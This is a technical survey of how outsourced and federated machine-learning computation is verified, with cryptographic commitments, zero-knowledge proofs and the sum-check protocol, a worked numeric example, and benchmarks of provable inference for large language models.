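# Verifying outsourced machine-learning computation: cryptographic proofs and embedded check values compared

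## The problem of checking machine-learning work done by someone else

Verifiable machine learning is the study of how a party that has trained or run a model can convince others that it did the work as agreed. The party that did the computation is the *prover*, and whoever checks the result is the *verifier*. Checking is of little use unless it takes far less work than repeating the computation. Methods include trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and data embedding. With cryptographic proofs, the prover supplies a proof that the verifier can test quickly and that a cheating prover has almost no chance of forging. In data embedding, the verifier adds secret check values to the data before an untrusted party processes it, and accepts the result only if those values come out right. How well proofs and embedded check values work depends largely on who holds the data, which differs between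 the two settings where the problem arises.

### Outsourcing and federated learning

In outsourcing, one client hires one server. The client sends data and a training specification and gets back a trained model, or sends a single input and gets back a prediction. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third service, testing, where the server reports an accuracy figure and the client wants to know that it comes from the agreed test set and model.

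Clients hire servers because computation is expensive, which also gives the servers a reason to cheat. A server paid for a hundred passes over the data can stop after sixty, train on a subset, or answer queries with a smaller model than the one it advertised, and the client sees only the output. The server may also bias the model for its own gain, or produce a wrong result because of a preprocessing bug, a mistyped learning rate or a faulty chip. A check on the computation catches all of these in the same way, whatever the server's motive.

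Federated learning has many parties. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, define it as a setting in which several entities train a model together under the coordination of a central server, while each keeps its raw data at home. Training goes in rounds. Write θ for the weights of the shared model. At the start of a round, every participant *i* receives θ, trains on its own dataset Dᵢ of nᵢ examples, and sends back an update Δᵢ, the difference between its new weights and θ. The aggregator then combines the updates, usually by a weighted average:

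θ ← θ + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ, where n = Σᵢ nᵢ.

The participants may be phones or organisations. Avent and colleagues estimate that there may be up to ten billion phones, and expect 5% or more to drop out of any given round. Organisations typically number between 2 and 100, and this is called the "cross-silo" case. Most work on verification concerns organisations, since hospitals and banks have the machines to produce proofs and a reputation to lose. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that jointly train a money-laundering detector for a government. The banks may not show each other their transactions, yet each has to trust the others' contributions.

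In federated learning, both the participants and the aggregator can cheat. A participant can free-ride by sending back last round's weights with a little noise and still receive the shared model. It can also poison the model by crafting an update that damages it or plants a hidden behaviour in it. The aggregator can omit an update, replace one with arbitrary data, or insert an extra one, according to *Sok* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a survey of verifiable protocols for the cross-silo case. Both sides' work therefore has to be verified. This is harder than verifying outsourced work, because a client who hires a server knows what data the server was supposed to use, whereas a bank checking another bank's update does not know the other bank's data and must not learn it.

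### Correct and good are different properties

A result is *correct* if it equals the output of the declared computation on the declared data. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, spell out what a declaration should contain: the model architecture and its starting weights, the loss function, the optimiser with its settings, the number of passes over the data and, in the federated case, the rules for admitting and combining updates. For training this can be written

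θ_T = Train(D, θ₀, ρ),

where D is the dataset, θ₀ the initial weights, θ_T the weights after T steps, and ρ the random numbers that decide, among other things, the order of the examples. The verifier wants to know whether the θ_T it received is the one on the left of this equation.

Whether θ_T is a good model is a separate question from whether it was computed correctly. Honest training on mislabelled scans produces a correctly computed but useless model, and a server that cut its training short may still return one that performs well. Korneev and Ramon apply this distinction strictly, excluding from their survey the many defences that look for statistically unusual updates. They argue that an outlier may be rare but valid, and that such a filter does not verify how an update was computed.

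Scoring a returned model on held-out examples, the obvious check, measures its accuracy but does not rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a service provider. The provider will find it hard to lie about accuracy, because the bank can test the classifier on applications it has kept back. But the provider may have built in a backdoor that lets a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, turn a refusal into an approval. Only the holder of a secret key can work out which change to make.

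One construction for tampering with a model works for any model and relies on digital signatures. Without the key, finding even one input on which the clean and tampered models disagree is computationally infeasible, so a bigger test set does not help. A second construction covers two particular kinds of training with random features. The provider runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an inspector with the full weights and the training data cannot then tell the clean and tampered models apart.

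The formula above includes ρ because of the second construction. A proof that the server ran the right algorithm on the right data gives little assurance if the server chose its own randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues see three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the prover proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. They also point out that if the client hires the provider for its expertise and leaves it to choose the method, there is no independent declaration to check the work against, and no proof can remove this limit.

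Repeating the computation would settle whether the result is correct, but the client delegated the work to avoid doing it. In federated learning, as Xing and colleagues observe, a participant would also have to hand over its private data, and the traffic and computation would be unmanageable. If each of ten hospitals reran the training of the other nine, one round would require ninety training runs on top of the original ten.

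### One step of training

To check training, a verifier has to check a long chain of nearly identical steps. In the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, each step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. The b examples in a batch are the rows of a matrix X, and their labels are Y. Layer k of the network has the weight matrix Wₖ, and these matrices together make up θ. (Real networks have other components, such as bias terms, which don't change anything essential here.) Each step has four parts.

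**Forward pass.** Starting from A₀ = X, each layer computes

Zₖ = Aₖ₋₁ Wₖ and Aₖ = ReLU(Zₖ),

where ReLU, the activation function, sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest alone. The last layer skips the ReLU, and its Z is the prediction Ŷ.

**Loss.** A single number J measures how far the predictions are from the labels, averaged over the batch: J = (1/b) Σⱼ ℓ(ŷⱼ, yⱼ).

**Backward pass.** Write dM for the gradient of J with respect to a matrix M, that is, the direction in which changing M raises J fastest. The computation starts from dŶ, which is dZ for the last layer, and works back through the network:

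dWₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀ dZₖ, dAₖ₋₁ = dZₖ Wₖᵀ, and dZₖ₋₁ = dAₖ₋₁ ⊙ Sₖ₋₁.

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Sₖ₋₁ holds a 1 wherever Zₖ₋₁ was positive and a 0 elsewhere.

The update step subtracts the gradient, scaled by the learning rate η, from each layer's weights: Wₖ ← Wₖ − η dWₖ. Updating every layer turns θₜ into θₜ₊₁.

Nearly all the computation in training comes from three matrix products per layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a fully connected network with ten million weights and a batch of 64, these products require roughly 1.9 billion multiplications per step, and a training run may have many thousands of steps. The ReLU takes very little computation. The difficulty of proving these operations is distributed quite differently because of the arithmetic involved.

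### Field arithmetic and circuits

Most proof systems work on a finite field, the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. Real numbers must be converted to elements of this field, usually with a *fixed-point encoding*, which represents a real number a by the integer nearest to 2ˢ·a, taken modulo p, where s is the chosen number of binary places. With s = 8, 0.75 becomes 192 and −0.75 becomes p − 192.

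Sums work directly, but products need a correction. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.5 gives 192 × 128 = 24,576, which is 0.375 at a scale of 2¹⁶, and the result must be divided by 2⁸ and rounded to get back to 96. Values that grow too large wrap around the modulus and become meaningless, so designers keep quantities normalised and choose the rounding carefully, as Avent and colleagues note. Proofs over floating-point numbers, the format in which models normally train, are possible but add significant overhead, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) still treats integers as the natural choice. In practice, the declared computation has to use fixed-point arithmetic from the start, because weights from an ordinary floating-point run would differ in the last digits and fail an exact check.

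An *arithmetic circuit* is a computation written as additions and multiplications in such a field. For example, the formula y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a circuit with two multiplication gates and one addition gate. In Peng and colleagues' formulation, a circuit C takes a public input and a secret input called the witness. The prover claims to know a witness for which C outputs zero. To prove that a network f_θ with weights θ predicts ŷ for an input x, the prover uses (x, ŷ) as the public input and θ as the witness, and C computes f_θ(x) − ŷ.

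Matrix products fit this format, and there are efficient tools for proving them, such as the sum-check protocol, an interactive proof that a large sum has a claimed value. ReLU does not fit because it depends on whether a number is negative, which no short combination of sums and products can determine. The rounding after each multiplication has the same problem. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that early systems avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with squaring or a polynomial approximation, which meant proving statements about networks that hardly anyone uses. Later systems use dedicated methods to prove the real ReLU, so it is one of the main concerns in proving even though it takes the least computation in training.

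### Commitments and proofs

Before a server can prove anything about a dataset, both sides need a way to refer to that dataset without revealing it. A *commitment* is a short value that fixes hidden data. It is *hiding*, in that nobody can read the data off it, and *binding*, in that its author cannot later claim to have committed to something else. A hospital that publishes a commitment to its patient records in January cannot quietly swap the records in March. Lesaignoux and colleagues use a common form, the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number m, pick a random number o and publish

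c = m·G + o·H,

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, for example points on an elliptic curve. The random term masks m completely. Opening c to a different number would require knowing how G and H are related, which is a discrete logarithm problem and, for a well-chosen group, infeasible. With one public element for each coordinate, the same method compresses a whole matrix of weights into a single group element.

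Adding Pedersen commitments to m₁ and m₂, with random parts o₁ and o₂, gives a valid commitment to m₁ + m₂ with random part o₁ + o₂. A family of federated protocols relies on this property, called homomorphism.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the prover show that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. It has three defining properties:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover succeeds. If the server really made all hundred passes over the data, the client accepts its proof.
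- *Soundness*: a false statement passes only with a stated, very small probability. If the server made ninety-nine passes and claims a hundred, it might have one chance in a trillion of being believed.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement holds. A regulator can find out that a bank computed its update from the transactions it committed to, and the proof discloses nothing further about any transaction.

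In many systems, soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, because it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Zero knowledge applies only to the proof, so the update itself can still leak information about the training data.

### What a cheater is allowed to do

A guarantee is meaningful only relative to an assumed opponent, and papers use different names for these opponents. Korneev and Ramon distinguish three types. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but studies every message for private information. A *forger* may also falsify data but otherwise follows the protocol. A *malicious* party may do anything. For example, suppose an aggregator averages model updates from several hospitals. An honest-but-curious aggregator computes the right average and tries to reconstruct patient records from the updates. A forging one announces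 a false average. A malicious one might also send different models to different hospitals, or conspire with one hospital against the rest.

Curiosity is a reason for privacy, and only the other two are reasons for verification. A protocol may also make different assumptions about how each side will behave. In the outsourcing model of Sun and colleagues, for instance, the verifier is a government agency that follows the rules but would like to see the company's data and weights, so an ordinary proof, without zero knowledge, would not be enough.

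Korneev and Ramon found that nearly all protocols for checking aggregation in federated learning assume that participants are honest or merely curious, and that none of those they surveyed is secure if a participant and a server collude to get around the check. Lesaignoux and colleagues, by contrast, allow for up to half of the participants sending arbitrary weights and coordinating with each other, and for an aggregator that deviates from the protocol in any way. The aggregator must prove that it excluded outliers and averaged the rest according to the published rule, but the protocol relies on the outlier filter to stop bad participants. A free-rider whose made-up update looks ordinary would get through, because nobody has to prove that any training took place.

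### Four families of verification

A verifier can get assurance from hardware, with very little cryptography, if the computation runs in a *trusted execution environment*. This is a protected area of a processor that shields running code and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. It can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of which code it loaded. Using this hardware is much faster than producing a cryptographic proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Rizzini and colleagues note that published attacks on the hardware often weaken the protection.

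For federated protocols that rely on computation alone, Korneev and Ramon distinguish four families.

In *redundant aggregation*, the server aggregates extra values alongside the updates, and the participants check that the two results agree. In VerSA, for example, all participants use the same secret vectors to derive a second input from each update, and later compare the two totals. Some variants have the server combine digital signatures instead, but a dishonest server can pass the check by adding up updates that participants signed in an earlier round.

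The second family uses *homomorphic hashes and commitments*. Each participant publishes a commitment to its update. Anyone can add these commitments together to get a commitment to the true total, then check the server's announced total against it. The check requires little work from the server. VeriFL, a protocol in this family, also reduces the participants' work by testing a random combination of several rounds at once instead of testing each round separately.

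In the third family, *zero-knowledge proofs*, whoever performs a computation attaches a proof that the computation followed the declared rule. The computation can be the server's averaging or a participant's training. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent proof-of-training scheme for the federated setting that outsiders can verify too.

The fourth approach is *data embedding*, in which participants mix extra values into their data before sharing it and trust the result only if those values come out as expected. The survey gives two examples. VFL hides a secret point in each encoded update to check the sum, and PVD-FL adds random vectors to matrices to check their product.

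Only the last two families are candidates for checking training itself. Redundant aggregation and homomorphic schemes test only whether the server correctly added up what it received, so an update made of random numbers passes as easily as one from real training. These schemes are hard to extend to training because homomorphic commitments of this kind preserve sums, whereas a training step multiplies hidden matrices by one another and then applies ReLU, and the commitments preserve neither operation. In Korneev and Ramon's comparison, seventeen protocols check aggregation and only four check what participants compute locally, which fits this explanation. Three of the four use zero-knowledge proofs, for linear regression, a naive Bayes classifier and a small feedforward network, and the fourth is PVD-FL.

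A general zero-knowledge proof system can in principle handle any computation that can be written as a circuit, but the computing resources it needs limit its use. Data embedding is less general because it needs a suitable check value for each type of operation. Rizzini and colleagues exclude VFL's interpolation method from their survey because it cannot encode local training and because only those who hold the secret parameters can check anything, which excludes regulators and outside auditors. The case for embedding as a check on training therefore rests on matrix products, which make up most, but not all, of the arithmetic in a training step.

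## Proving that a network's output was computed correctly

Matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic in a network, so a proof that its output is correct begins with them. Suppose a server multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and W, and returns a matrix Z. The sum-check protocol lets the client check whether Z = AW in about n² operations, without repeating the n³ multiplications. Simpler tests, such as Freivalds' check, are just as fast, but sum-check also works when the client never sees some of the matrices, which is normal inside a network with many layers.

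### Turning a matrix into a polynomial

Number the rows and columns from 0 and write the numbers in binary. If n = 2ᵐ, the position of an entry is a string of m bits for its row and m bits for its column. The *multilinear extension* of A, written Ã, is the one polynomial that equals A at every such string of bits and has degree at most one in each variable. For a 2-by-2 matrix it is

Ã(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·A₀₀ + (1−x)y·A₀₁ + x(1−y)·A₁₀ + xy·A₁₁.

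Setting x = 1 and y = 0 leaves only A₁₀. But x and y can be any elements of the field, so Ã(10, 6) has a value even though the matrix has no row 10.

The extension spreads errors. If two matrices differ in a single entry out of a million, their extensions still disagree almost everywhere, because two different multilinear polynomials in 2m variables agree on at most a fraction 2m/p of all points, where p is the size of the field. The client can therefore wait until it has received Z, pick a random point (q, r), and check this one equation:

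Z̃(q, r) = Σⱼ Ã(q, j)·W̃(j, r), with j running over all strings of m bits.

When q and r are bit strings, this equation is the usual definition of an entry in a matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in q and r, so if they agree on all bit strings, they agree everywhere.

### The sum-check protocol, round by round

The client can compute the left side, v, from Z. The server (the prover) must now convince the client (the verifier) that the sum on the right also equals v. Let g(j₁, …, jₘ) = Ã(q, j)·W̃(j, r), where j₁, …, jₘ are the bits of j.

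1. The prover leaves the first variable open and sums over the rest. It sends the polynomial h₁(X) = Σ g(X, j₂, …, jₘ). Both factors of g have degree one in X, so h₁ has degree two and three coefficients describe it.
2. The verifier checks that h₁(0) + h₁(1) = v and rejects if not. It then picks a random field element s₁ and sends it. The number h₁(s₁) becomes the new claimed total, this time for the sum of g(s₁, j₂, …, jₘ) over the remaining m − 1 bits.
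3. The two parties repeat this for each remaining variable. In round k the prover sends hₖ, and the verifier checks that hₖ(0) + hₖ(1) equals hₖ₋₁(sₖ₋₁) before it picks sₖ.
4. After m rounds there is nothing left to sum. The verifier computes Ã(q, s)·W̃(s, r) at the point s = (s₁, …, sₘ) and accepts if the result equals hₘ(sₘ).

If v is wrong, the true h₁ fails the first check, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at two points at most, and the prover does not know s₁ when it sends its polynomial, so it enters the next round with another false claim with probability at least 1 − 2/p. In the last round, the verifier computes the true value itself and catches any claim that is still false. A false total therefore survives all m rounds with probability at most 2m/p.

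Adding the chance that (q, r) was an unlucky point brings the soundness error for the whole product to at most 4m/p. For n = 1,024 and the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is 40/p, or about 2 in 10¹⁷.

### A 2-by-2 product modulo 97

Take p = 97 and the following matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 5], W = [4 1; 2 3], Z = AW = [8 7; 22 18].

Their extensions are

Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy,
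W̃(x, y) = 4 − 2x − 3y + 4xy,
Z̃(x, y) = 8 + 14x − y − 3xy.

The client receives Z and draws q = 10 and r = 20. It computes Z̃(10, 20) = 8 + 140 − 20 − 600 = −472, which is 13 modulo 97. The server must prove that the sum is 13. Since n = 2, there is only one variable and one round. The two factors are Ã(10, X) = 21 + 11X and W̃(X, 20) = 41 + 78X, and the server multiplies them and sends

h(X) = 85 + 52X + 82X².

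The client finds h(0) = 85 and h(1) = 25, which sum to 110, or 13 modulo 97. It draws s = 6 and gets h(6) = 51. For the final check, it computes Ã(10, 6) = 87 and W̃(6, 20) = 24 from the matrices. Their product is 2,088, which is also 51 modulo 97, so the client accepts.

Now let the server return 19 in place of 18 in the bottom right corner. The client's value for Z̃(10, 20) changes from 13 to 19. The honest polynomial no longer passes, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. The server's best option is a polynomial that passes the first check and agrees with h at two points, for example

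h′(X) = 91 + 44X + 84X².

Here h′(0) + h′(1) = 91 + 25 = 116, which is 19 modulo 97, as required. But at s = 6 the client gets h′(6) = 81, while the matrices still give 51, so it rejects. The server would have escaped detection if the client had drawn s = 1 or 3, where h′ and h agree, or if q or r had been 0, since the altered entry would then have no effect. The chance of either is about 4%, which is why real systems use far larger fields.

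### What the proof costs the prover

The server has already computed Z. To prepare the proof, it computes Ã(q, j) and W̃(j, r) for all n values of j, which takes about one multiplication per entry of A and W, or about 2n² in total. This gives two lists of n numbers. The first round takes a few operations per number. After receiving s₁, the server merges each pair of numbers a₀ and a₁ whose positions differ only in the first bit into (1 − s₁)a₀ + s₁a₁, which halves the length of both lists. The total number of operations across all rounds is therefore roughly proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, a sum less than 2n.

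The extra work grows as n², while the work of computing the matrix product grows as n³. For n = 1,000, the extra work adds about two million multiplications to a billion, or 0.2%.

### Chaining layers: SafetyNets

The client has a network's input and final output but not the matrices in between. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) shows how to check all the layers without sending those matrices. It adapts the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol, a layer-by-layer interactive proof, and combines it with Justin Thaler's version of sum-check for matrix products.

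The proof works backwards from the output. Layer k computes Zₖ = Aₖ₋₁Wₖ, and sum-check on this product ends with a check that needs the values W̃ₖ(s, r) and Ãₖ₋₁(q, s). In SafetyNets, the client knows the weights and computes the first value itself. It does not know the activations Aₖ₋₁, so the server states the second value, which becomes the next claim to prove.

SafetyNets squares each entry of Zₖ₋₁ to get Aₖ₋₁. Squaring the polynomial Z̃ₖ₋₁ would not give Ãₖ₋₁, because the degree would be too high, but the following sum does:

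Ãₖ₋₁(q, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Ĩ(q, i)·Ĩ(s, j)·Z̃ₖ₋₁(i, j)²,

where Ĩ is the extension of the identity matrix. When q and s are strings of bits, Ĩ is 1 for the matching i and j and 0 for all others, so the sum picks out one squared entry. A second run of sum-check, with polynomials of degree three, reduces this to a claim about Z̃ₖ₋₁ at a random point. Zₖ₋₁ is again a matrix product, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input, which the client holds. A lie about the output has to turn into a lie about some earlier layer at every step, and in the end it becomes a lie about data that the client can check.

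Ghodsi and colleagues tested two networks. The one for images of handwritten digits had two convolutional layers (which count as matrix products with sparse weights) and a fully connected output layer. The one for speech recognition had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. The activation functions had to square their inputs, and pooling layers had to sum values instead of taking the maximum. The networks used softmax, which turns the last layer's scores into probabilities, only at the output, where the client computed it.

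The networks reached 99.4% accuracy on the standard digits and about 75% on speech, roughly matching versions with ReLU. Using integers caused more difficulty, because the weights and inputs had to be scaled up and rounded, and every squaring roughly doubles the number of digits. On one digit task, raising both scaling factors from 4 to 64 increased the largest value in the network from 4 × 10⁸ to 5.6 × 10²¹, too large for arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime. A much deeper network of this kind would have needed far larger numbers.

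For the speech network, the proof added 5% to the server's running time. The client's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, for batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs. Most of the check consists of evaluating the weights' extensions once per batch, so larger batches reduce the checking time per input. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and the soundness error was below 2⁻³⁰.

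The 5% was measured against the same integer network on the same laptop processor, with nothing hidden from the client, so it doesn't apply to ordinary inference. Still, it shows how little the matrix products add to the computation needed for a proof.

SafetyNets also requires the client to be online to send random challenges, and a third party has no reason to trust the transcript afterwards. Later systems remove this interaction with the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover therefore cannot choose the challenges freely, and anyone can check the proof later.

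### Why ReLU and softmax are harder

Sum-check needs polynomials of low degree. ReLU is zero on the half of the field that represents negative numbers, so a polynomial that computes it has a degree of about p/2 or more. The prover therefore has to supply extra values that make the result easy to check.

One method is *bit decomposition*. For a 16-bit number z, the prover supplies bits b₀ to b₁₅ and proves that

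z = −2¹⁵b₁₅ + 2¹⁴b₁₄ + … + 2b₁ + b₀,

that bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i, so that each really is a bit, and that the output is (1 − b₁₅)·z. The top bit b₁₅ is 1 exactly when z is negative. All these equations have low degree, but the prover must commit to 16 new values for each ReLU. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs and a batch of 64. Its product has 64 million multiplications, and sum-check covers them all with about a million extra operations and no new committed values apart from the result. The 64,000 ReLUs after it add a million committed bits, each with its own equation.

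Rounding has the same difficulty. To divide v by B, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder with v = qB + r, and must also prove that r lies between 0 and B − 1. Without this *range check*, the prover could cheat. For v = 1,000 and B = 256, the right answer is q = 3 and r = 232, but q = 0 and r = 1,000 also satisfy the equation.

A *lookup table* replaces many bits with one entry. The designer lists all permitted pairs of input and output, such as the 65,536 pairs (z, ReLU(z)) for 16-bit numbers, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the list. In a widely used method, LogUp, a random combination turns each pair into a single number. If the prover looked up the numbers f₁, …, f_N and the table contains t₁, …, t_M, it proves that

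Σᵢ 1/(X − fᵢ) = Σₖ mₖ/(X − tₖ)

at a random X, where mₖ counts how often it used entry k. A number that is missing from the table leaves a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can cancel.

Lookups have a weakness in small fields. If a prover used the same false value f p times, where p is the field's prime modulus, the fractions would add up to p/(X − f), which is zero modulo p, and the false value would pass the check. This is a practical concern in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models that works modulo a 31-bit prime because such numbers fit a processor's word. One proof can involve 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, hundreds of times p, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and proves that no other quantity can wrap around the modulus. The random challenges come from a much larger extension of the field, which keeps the soundness error small.

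Softmax combines all these difficulties. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token's *attention* step scores the token against all earlier ones and turns the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp(cᵢ − c_max) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ − c_max).

The prover has to show that c_max is the largest score, look up each exponential, add them up, and prove a division with its remainder. The number of scores grows with the square of the text length. Each attention head in each layer has about 8.4 million scores at 4,096 tokens and 134 million at 16,384.

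In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers four models of just over a billion parameters at 512 tokens, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time. The linear layers took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of totals of 41 to 59 seconds, although they do most of the arithmetic. In Sable, attention accounts for about half the work at 16,384 tokens.

### The second route: one circuit and a general proof system

A developer can also compile the whole network into an arithmetic circuit and give it to a general-purpose proof system, instead of designing a protocol around the layers. Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, is the best known. Its input is a list of constraints, each requiring the product of two linear expressions to equal a third. The earlier example y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ becomes two constraints, w₁·x₁ = u and w₂·x₂ = y − u.

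Written this way, a product of two hidden n-by-n matrices needs n³ constraints, which removes the advantage of sum-check. For n = 1,000, that is a billion constraints for a single product. The largest circuits in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 25.3 million constraints.

A Groth16 proof consists of three points on an elliptic curve. It takes up 128 to 192 bytes on the usual curves, however large the network is, and a verifier can check it in milliseconds. However, Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit. A group of parties generates the public parameters from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Changing the network's architecture requires a new setup, but changing its weights does not if they are part of the hidden witness.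 Proving is slow because it requires elliptic-curve operations for every value in the circuit, and each operation is far slower than a field multiplication.

Most compilers for machine learning now target a newer format, PLONKish, which supports lookup tables and in many versions needs only one setup for all circuits up to a given size. Proving still takes far more time and memory than plain inference. Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which it took at least 10,000 times as long and used hundreds of gigabytes of memory for medium-sized models. Some of this work is unnecessary, because compilers assemble circuits from ready-made pieces that each include every range check they might need. A tool that removes only the checks already implied by the rest of the circuit cut proving time by a third on average. Removing a check that is not implied would let a server prove outputs that the network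 never produced.

Proofs based on sum-check are larger, and their size depends mainly on the commitment scheme they use. They range from 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, a 2024 system whose commitments use elliptic curves, to 135 megabytes for Sable, whose commitments use only hash functions. Sum-check and hash-based commitments need no setup, but some other commitments do. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a layer-by-layer proof for a single transformer block took 692 seconds to set up and 41 seconds to generate. Checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, twice as long as running the block, so a verifier who has the weights gains nothing from a proof for a computation that small.

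### Hiding weights and inputs

With a general circuit, hiding the weights only requires moving them from the public input to the witness. Layer-by-layer proofs need two additions.

The first is a commitment to the weights. In SafetyNets the client evaluates W̃ₖ(s, r) itself, which it cannot do if the weights are secret. The provider therefore commits to the weights once, using a scheme that lets it later prove the value of their extension at any point. It then supplies such a proof wherever the client would have evaluated the extension. The same method hides an input. If the model's weights are published, anyone can recompute the commitment and see which model it belongs to. For a closed model, the proof shows only that the provider keeps using the weights it committed to.

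The second addition keeps the prover's messages from revealing hidden values. The polynomials that the prover sends are sums over these values, so each one leaks a little information about them. Solberg leaves this protection out of Sable and estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. The standard remedy is *masking*. The prover commits to a random polynomial, called the mask, and the two sides run sum-check on the sum of the real polynomial and a random multiple of the mask, so that the messages look random.

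Even then, the proof usually reveals the architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes more general constraint systems that hide the architecture too, but generating a proof with stronger privacy usually requires more computation.

### Floating-point hardware and exact proofs

An exact proof needs a single correct answer, which ordinary inference does not have. Graphics processors run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order in which a processor adds numbers can change with the software and with how many requests it handles at once. Solberg points out that one different token is enough to change all the text that follows it.

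Most systems replace the model with an integer version and prove that version's computation. In Sable, the server must also run the integer version, which reduces accuracy somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version's most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by less than two points.

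If the provider serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider then has no proof to offer. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that such failures leak information, because whether they occur depends on hidden values inside the model. Song's alternative leaves the serving software unchanged, records what it computed, and proves for a random sample of blocks that each result lies within rounding error of the correct one. Each block starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next. The guarantee is weaker, and at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass every time. Proving is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

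A more radical approach makes the proof itself approximate. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a layer-by-layer proof in which both prover and verifier round their numbers. For two thresholds Δ₀ < Δ, the verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact result and, except with small probability, rejects any output that is off by more than Δ. If the error falls between the thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject.

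Soundness is the hard part to prove. A false polynomial over a finite field agrees with the true one at only a few points, but over real or complex numbers it can come close to the true one at a great many. A cheating prover can then shrink its error a little in every round until the error falls within the tolerance. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues had solved this problem for sum-check alone. To extend the solution to whole circuits, Das and colleagues keep all evaluation points on the unit circle of the complex plane, where they can bound the errors. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every step.

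This settles a question of principle, but the precision it requires is impractical. Under the paper's bound, Δ₀ must be smaller than Δ by a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to the circuit's depth. For a circuit with 100 layers and 2⁴⁰ gates, the main term is about 50,000 bits before any constant factor, while GPU number formats have 4 to 64 bits. The bound may be far from tight, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic is much less precise than it requires. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial approximations.

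### The largest models proved so far

By late 2026, the largest model with proved inference was Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters. The proof system was FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced that November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token uses only a small part of the network, here about 17 billion parameters. Among models in which every token uses all the weights, the largest with proved inference are Solberg's two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The table compares these systems with zkLLM. The zkLLM timings come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve timings come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

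| System | Model | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 2.4 s | 183 kB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | about 110 tokens per second | 17 s | 18.8 MB | yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics processor. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. It must also commit to each model's weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

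Pogorelec reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times as much for Sable, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. However, FlashProve's baseline was a fast 8-bit server, while Sable's was Solberg's own integer server, which processed large batches of prompts 2.7 times more slowly than an 8-bit server.

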